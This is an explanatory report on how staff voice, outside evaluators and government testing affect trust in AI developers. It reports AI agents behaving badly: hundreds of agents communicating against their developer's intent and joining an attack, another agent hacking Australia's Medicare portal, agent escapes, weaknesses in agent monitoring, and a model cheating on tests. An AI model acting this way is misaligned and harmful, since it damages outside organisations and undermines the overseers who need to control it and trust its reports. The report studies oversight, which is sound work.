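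OpenAI said in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

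Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence whether the company retaliated, and most of its staff probably can't either. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains why the company's denial does little to reassure staff. A company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so staff would expect the same denial either way. The researchers also have reasons to defend their reputations. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, which might seem risky if they had something to hide, but he added that he did not expect the company to accept.

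The way OpenAI handled the dismissals may affect trust almost as much as whether it had good grounds. Even if all three broke the rules, colleagues who cannot see the evidence, and who hear that nobody gave the three a written explanation, still cannot tell what they can do without risking dismissal. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns protects reports to public authorities but lists the "use of alternative communication channels" without authorisation as misconduct. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator, which is not a public authority, could be unsure whether the policy protects her or treats her conduct as a violation. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

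The researchers' own words suggest that being able to speak up had once helped them trust OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so. In the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three recalled that they could disagree openly and said this was part of what made OpenAI special. They were trying to persuade OpenAI to keep that culture, so they may have exaggerated how open it had been, but Korbak wrote his post before he lost his job. His post fits the idea that people value being heard even when they dislike the decisions.

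Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If this is true, the dismissals did damage beyond the loss of three researchers, but the claim is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute.

Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November.

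On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The three researchers objected that the agreements made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Wang had already worried, in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening.

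### What most staff think

No published survey seems to measure whether staff at the leading developers trust their employers' safety decisions. The closest is an anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University, open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers concerns staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report, which could show how many respondents fear retaliation, but staff with a grievance may be more likely to choose to take part.

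Resignations and open letters don't show how much staff in general trust safety decisions, because the people behind them feel unusually strongly and many can afford to lose their jobs. Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo and two others who later left OpenAI appeared not to have signed the letter to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Judging opinion at the company by the 2024 departures would therefore miss the 95% of staff who had backed him six months before. But their signatures are no better as a measure of trust in safety decisions, since colleagues could see who had signed and the company's future was at stake.

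People who object in public may not be typical of all objectors. Over 12 months, AIWI documented 16 cases in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, while its whole collection includes only six named people.

Departures would also distort a proper survey. Suppose that 100 people work on safety at a developer and 80 of them trust its decisions. If 10 of the other 20 resign, measured trust rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90), although nobody has changed their mind. To learn whether giving staff a say had increased their trust, a developer would therefore need to survey the same people over time, including those who leave.

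## Can outside evaluators make a developer more trusted?

Most people cannot inspect a developer's safety decisions, and staff who can may be afraid to talk about them. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Its findings give people evidence that doesn't come from the developer, but this only helps if they trust the evaluator.

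### How trust passes through an evaluator

An evaluator affects other people's trust in four steps:

1. The developer gives the evaluator access to models, records or staff.
2. The evaluator judges how safe the model is, or how good the company's practices are.
3. It publishes that judgement, or as much of it as the developer allows.
4. Readers decide how far to believe the evaluator, and trust the developer more or less as a result.

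Only the evaluator checks anything directly. Everyone else relies on its competence and honesty, and on its having seen enough to judge.

Much depends on the first three steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate. If a careful evaluator approves adequate safeguards 90% of the time and inadequate ones 20% of the time, its approval should raise her estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If a rushed evaluator approves adequate safeguards just as often but inadequate ones 60% of the time, its approval should raise her estimate only to 60%.

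Now suppose the developer hires three careful evaluators, who reach their results independently, and publishes only a favourable report. If the safeguards are inadequate, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three will approve them, so the report should raise her estimate only to 67%. To tell which figure applies, a reader needs to know how long the evaluator had and whether other reports exist.

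An unfavourable report from the careful evaluator should lower her estimate to 11%. A developer that wants only to be trusted more therefore has a reason to avoid careful evaluators, unless it is confident that it will pass.

### Before release, after an incident, or throughout

OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4. In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using two versions of the model, its raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, but METR still reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same way. A developer's right of approval therefore does not always keep bad news from the public, but readers cannot know whether the developer withheld other findings.

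Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Even with more time, evaluators who test models only just before launch would miss dangerous models that are never released. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

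Investigators who arrive after an incident can study how models behaved outside a staged test. But they come too late to prevent the harm, and the developer decides whether to invite them. METR has argued that a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that this could take weeks or months.

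Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it trains, tests and uses its models. Apollo Research and others have argued that embedded evaluators watching OpenAI's tests might have averted the Hugging Face attack, according to 24 Ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*. That is hard to know, because an evaluator without the power to stop a test might have had no more effect than the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring. Executives may, however, take a warning more seriously if the person giving it can publish it.

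### The Hugging Face investigation

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is unusually open about the conditions they worked under.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

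- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how the agents reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test had contributed, which OpenAI asked them to add.

The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would work. These questions would probably matter most to someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI in future.

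OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

When a company supplies the evidence about itself, an investigator has to consider what might be missing. On its first two visits, METR's team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger set. The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Readers can therefore rely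 on METR's word, rather than OpenAI's, that the records were nearly complete.

The analysis is harder to rely on. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team used AI agents to analyze them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes and often described events too charitably, from the point of view of the agent under investigation. The team found no case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out.

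OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, whereas the team's private report had more than a hundred. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings but changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also admitted that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions. The admission is a reason to trust their honesty, but also to give their facts more weight than their praise for OpenAI.

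About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) repeated these figures when it questioned whether OpenAI's nonprofit was overseeing the company properly. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

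These reactions show that the attack hurt OpenAI's standing, but not how much the investigation contributed, because OpenAI had already disclosed the attack in July. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the report gave readers reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to control its models, but also some reason to think better of its integrity, since OpenAI had let outsiders publish embarrassing findings. Measuring the net effect would require comparing people who read the report with similar people who knew only about the attack.

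METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer and found several vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review may well have made OpenAI more trustworthy while giving the public little new reason to trust it.

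### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

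Evaluators also had their own conditions. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Apollo considers it essential to be able to explain the terms and limits of its work publicly and publish its own conclusions. These conditions would help readers judge how much to trust an evaluator's approval.

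Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, meets several of them. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

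However, METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its power, because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

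OpenAI followed with four agreements on 16 November. As quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's announcement gave each evaluator a different task:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
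| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment is undecided |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |

OpenAI said the evaluators would get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. This is much more access than a few days with a finished model. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to NPR's report on the agreements, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, and none of the evaluators can read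 the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit the evidence that Apollo publishes to support its conclusions, which could make them hard for others to check, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out.

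None of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a gap thezvi considers central. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, since OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence release decisions. OpenAI told critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

The November terms look like a real improvement on earlier practice, but they give less access than Altman promised. People who heard the promise may therefore trust OpenAI less than if it had announced the same pilot without the promise.

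The terms of an evaluation also matter because having an outside evaluator has become a weak sign that a developer can be trusted. Six large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to using an independent evaluator when they signed a White House accord in September. A developer gives a stronger sign when it gives up its veto over what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic has done with METR.

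### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can favour lenient ones, and evaluators know they may lose access if they write a harsh report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Even with such laws, there would be few evaluators to choose from, because only a few dozen organisations do this work and people with the right expertise have often worked with the companies they would be judging.

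Financial auditors face similar pressures, since they too depend on the companies they examine. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that empirical research on auditing shows these incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, even without outright fraud, but it does not give the size of the bias. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The case shows how other business with a client can compromise an audit, though a single scandal cannot establish how often this happens.

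Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The press releases about the evaluation did not address this possible conflict of interest, according to NPR.

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it is not fully independent. It used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. It has disclosed that such credits, and its work with unreleased models, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at these companies. Disclosures like these, which AEF-1 calls for, let readers be more sceptical where they should be, but they do not remove the bias.

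Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. Evaluators would also have to stop working with a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom do.

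This would address both selection and payment. It would not by itself give evaluators access, because a developer could pay its share and still refuse to show them much. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for guaranteed access and for sanctions on companies that retaliate against evaluators.

### Secrets and weak tests

Developers have legitimate secrets. The details of how they trained a model may be commercially valuable, but evaluators may also need them to judge its risks. According to Reuters, some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have also discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. The ban might protect secrets, but it would make evaluators more dependent on a single developer.

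METR's terms with Anthropic are a better remedy, since they limit redactions to a few categories and let METR dispute any redaction publicly. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they can learn that it was withheld and whether METR thinks it matters.

Even a fully independent evaluator with full access could be wrong, because the science of testing AI is immature. Results from one setting may not predict how a model behaves in another, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which a model secretly does things that people don't want. It found that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Researchers who run these tests replied that extreme scenarios show what a model can do,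 even if they don't show what it will usually do. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it doesn't justify headlines that present the results as forecasts.

The obvious remedies are better experimental design and shared standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests, though a standard written by a developer would need outside review. Embedded evaluators could also rely less on staged scenarios. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models attempted subversion during OpenAI's ordinary internal use, where the models have less reason to suspect a test.

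### Opening the tests to anyone

Developers can also invite far more people to look for faults. In public red-teaming, volunteers try to make a model misbehave, as they did at the Defcon conference in 2023. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report flaws that meet its criteria. If anyone can join, the developer is less able to choose lenient testers, and would find it harder to put pressure on a thousand strangers than on one small non-profit.

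But such testers normally see only what the developer shows them, so they would not have found the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer usually also decides which reports earn a reward and which flaws to fix. It may restrict what testers can publish, which would again leave the public relying on the developer's account.

Even a full count of the flaws would be hard to interpret. A hundred reports might mean that the model was weak or that many people had tested it thoroughly, and a low count might mean only that the rewards were too small to attract skilled testers. Readers would also need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, and how many of the flaws the developer fixed.

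The number of flaws volunteers find does not measure trust. Volunteers who lose trust in a model may still come to trust its developer more if they see their reports lead to repairs. Organisers could test this by asking volunteers how much they trust the model and the developer before the event, straight afterwards, and again once the developer has responded. They would also need to ask people who had only read about the results, since a bug bounty can improve a developer's reputation with the wider public only through such readers.

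## Do regulators trust a developer more when they can test its models?

Government officials who test a model have some of the same problems as private evaluators, including too little time and a developer that controls what they see. But their trust has different consequences. A user who distrusts a developer can stop using its chatbot, while a regulator has to decide how closely to inspect the company and must explain to ministers, courts and the public why it relies on the company. The regulator may also be able to compel the company to answer questions.

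Regulators show trust in a developer mainly by choosing not to check some things. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the developer is hiding a serious fault. Officials should inspect whenever they think the chance of a hidden fault is above 5%. If testing the model lowers their estimate from 8% to 4%, they can reasonably skip the inspection. If it lowers their estimate from 40% to 20%, they trust the developer more but should still inspect. Even fairly confident officials may inspect, because they would have to explain themselves if something went wrong.

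Researchers do not appear to have asked officials how much they trust an AI developer before and after testing its models. The available evidence comes from research on other industries and from governments' recent statements and actions on AI.

### Cooperation first, with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start by cooperating with a company and get tougher only if it doesn't respond. They pictured the options as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. Most cases should end near the base because the company knows that harsher penalties can follow. If it starts to comply, the regulator goes back to cooperating.

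Punishing first wastes a regulator's money and antagonises companies that would have complied anyway, but relying only on persuasion lets less willing companies exploit the regulator. Under the enforcement pyramid, regulators start with persuasion and escalate to punishment if it fails. Officials can therefore begin by relying on a company without risking much, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they trust it.

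Cooperation also requires regular, friendly contact, which makes regulatory capture easier, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public-interest group that would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. Because a group could also be captured, they wanted several to compete for the role. For AI, a consumer or safety organisation might read the results of government tests and challenge a lenient deal, though developers would probably object that this exposed their secrets.

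The pyramid may work less well for AI than for most industries. It depends on companies believing that the regulator would use the sanctions at the top, but a government that regards its leading developer as a national asset may never suspend it. Starting with persuasion also assumes that society can tolerate a first offence, which is true of a small factory spill but not of a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

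### What studies of inspectors have measured

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's study of nursing home inspections in Australia. *Trust and Compliance* (1994) found that homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. If the link is causal, trusting a company can make it more trustworthy. However, inspectors may have been warmer towards managers who were already trying to improve. The study also measured whether managers felt trusted, not whether inspectors trusted them.

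For *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), a study of regulatory capture, Makkai and Braithwaite surveyed nursing home inspectors and distinguished three attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough. The three were only weakly related, so an inspector could sympathise with a home and still be strict with it. This suggests that close contact with a developer need not make officials lenient. But none of these attitudes is the same as willingness to rely on a company's unverified claims.

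Nursing-home inspectors could also compare many similar homes, walk through the rooms and talk to residents. Officials who oversee advanced AI have only a handful of developers to compare, and they depend more on what each company chooses to show them because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI. The week before, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had argued that the public should not have to rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". But the institute can test models only if developers agree, and it cannot block a release.

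In 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported that they could routinely get round its safeguards. Anthropic released the model, as it was free to do. The case shows that officials can learn something unfavourable about a model without gaining any power over it. It doesn't show that Anthropic was unusually careless, since other developers' safeguards had similar weaknesses at the time. The British institute has also warned that its evaluations are not comprehensive and do not designate any system as safe, so other regulators should not treat a good result as proof that a model is safe.

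A US executive order of June 2026 set up a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies measure these abilities with classified tests. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that get to use it early. Developers can decline to take part.

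A draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just above the 20 suggested in the AEF-1 standard. Fourteen calendar days would have allowed ten working days.

The testing process may give the officials who run it good reasons to trust or distrust a developer, but it gives everyone else very few. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside has the role or expertise to catch mistakes. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it.

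The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has struggled. It has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could now change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more of both, which could mean the company expects to do well in tests or prefers a tester that is indebted to it.

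### Europe's code and its enforcement powers

The European Union began by cooperating, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice shows them how to comply. Independent experts wrote the code and published it in July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces these rules, counted more than 1,000 participants in the consultation, including developers, academics and campaign groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while Meta publicly refused.

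In this case, developers took part in the regulator's decision rather than the other way round. Makkai and Braithwaite found that organisations complied better when their executives felt some control, which suggests that taking part might help with compliance. It also gave developers a chance to weaken the rules. In guidelines published that July, the Commission told developers that they would benefit from increased trust if they adhered to the code. This is a rare case of a regulator explicitly offering trust in return for cooperation, but it was a promise about officials' behaviour, and nobody appears to have measured whether their attitudes changed.

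The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers and, if the information is inadequate, evaluate the model itself. The Act also lets it tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers don't need its permission to release one.

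The promised trust soon proved limited for OpenAI and Anthropic. After their models attacked outside organisations that summer, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the two had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that it received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

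Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative", though his firm represents AI companies and he may see the change from their side. The requests do not necessarily mean that officials had lost trust, because the Commission had no power to enforce these rules before August. Officials might have had the same doubts all along and acted on them as soon as they could.

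The Commission's powers over models still in testing are also uncertain. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On that reading, officials could investigate an escape but would have little power to check beforehand whether one was likely.

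| | What officials can see | Can they stop a release? | What officials have said about relying on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Models that developers agree to share | No | Sunak: companies should not mark their own homework |
| United States | Models that developers agree to share, for up to 30 days under the June order | No | President Trump has welcomed "self-policing" |
| European Union | Documents on request, and the model itself if these are inadequate | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards | Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief: competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough |

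The statements in the last column are a poor guide to trust because politicians make them to defend a policy. Trump praised self-policing only months after ordering officials to seek access to powerful models. Virkkunen is responsible for enforcement, and she gave her warning, reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, in public.

The table also suggests why comparing the developers that governments test with those they don't would be misleading. In Britain and the United States, a government can test a model only if the developer cooperates, so officials may trust the companies they test more for reasons unrelated to the results. Under the EU's rules, officials might test a model because they don't believe its developer, so the companies they test may be the ones they trust least. To isolate the effect of testing, researchers would have to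 survey the same officials before and after a test and ask which of the developer's other claims they would accept without checking.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government depended on OpenAI to report what had happened, though no Australian official had agreed to rely on the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

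Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, although a call from OpenAI to a minister or the institute would probably have shortened it.

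The email seems to have been broadly accurate. OpenAI described the weakness in the portal, offered to brief the agency and provide evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. The agency's specialists tested the portal and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. This supported one of OpenAI's claims but did little to protect its reputation with the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and the chair of a parliamentary inquiry on AI called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The month of silence gave officials reason to wonder what else OpenAI had not told them.

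According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon apologised at a hearing on 6 October and said OpenAI had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people". He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to share partial information. It had since told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This prompt report is encouraging, but OpenAI made it under national scrutiny.

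All this shows anger and a loss of reputation, but it does not measure trust. The closest survey, by JWS Research, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But it took place in August, before the public knew about the breach, and had no questions about OpenAI. The private messages reveal more than the public statements because they show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They did not feel able to rely on the company even for the timing of the announcement.

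The government has since set up a taskforce, begun a review and considered requiring companies to report such incidents. OpenAI supports a reporting requirement, which would make the government less dependent on developers' goodwill. It would also correct a bad incentive. If officials react much more harshly to a late report than to an incident they never hear about, a developer that has already waited too long has a reason to stay silent. But a requirement works only if officials have some chance of detecting unreported incidents. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia, but the committee had no obvious way to check this.

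### The White House accord and an industry standards body

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on safety. It has four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. One of its aims is to develop technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

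The accord gives regulators little new reason to trust the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common way of testing, and that the reports go to each company's own board. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States makes a similar criticism. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, whereas the accord mostly sets out what companies "believe" they "should" do. The signatories also declare that they are committed to these steps, so a company that ignored them would at least break a public promise, though officials might never know without access to the reports.

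Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on a standards body for the most advanced AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that a US-led body should vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He based the proposal on FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that by late September the three companies were reportedly planning to run the body themselves.

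FINRA is a private body, supervised by a government agency, that can fine brokers or bar them from the business. An AI body with similar powers could do more than the accord, and perhaps more than the British or American institutes, because it could hold back a dangerous model. Without such powers, it might find faults that nobody had to fix. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to correct what testers find.

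Some regulators distrust AI developers' motives for working together. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He fears the leading developers would use them to keep out competitors.

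If he is right, this would be a form of capture in which the industry writes the rules itself and doesn't need to win over a regulator. Government supervision would help only if officials could see the test results and overrule the body. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy would also give public-interest groups seats on the body and access to the same results, so that people with nothing to gain from a release could object to a lenient decision.

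## Which conditions make participation raise trust, and which make it lower trust?

AI developers have not tried enough kinds of participation for anyone to compare their effects on trust. Researchers know more about older hazardous industries, especially nuclear power. People who live near a nuclear plant depend on managers whose work they cannot inspect, and users of an AI model similarly depend on its developers.

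### A board that could close the plant

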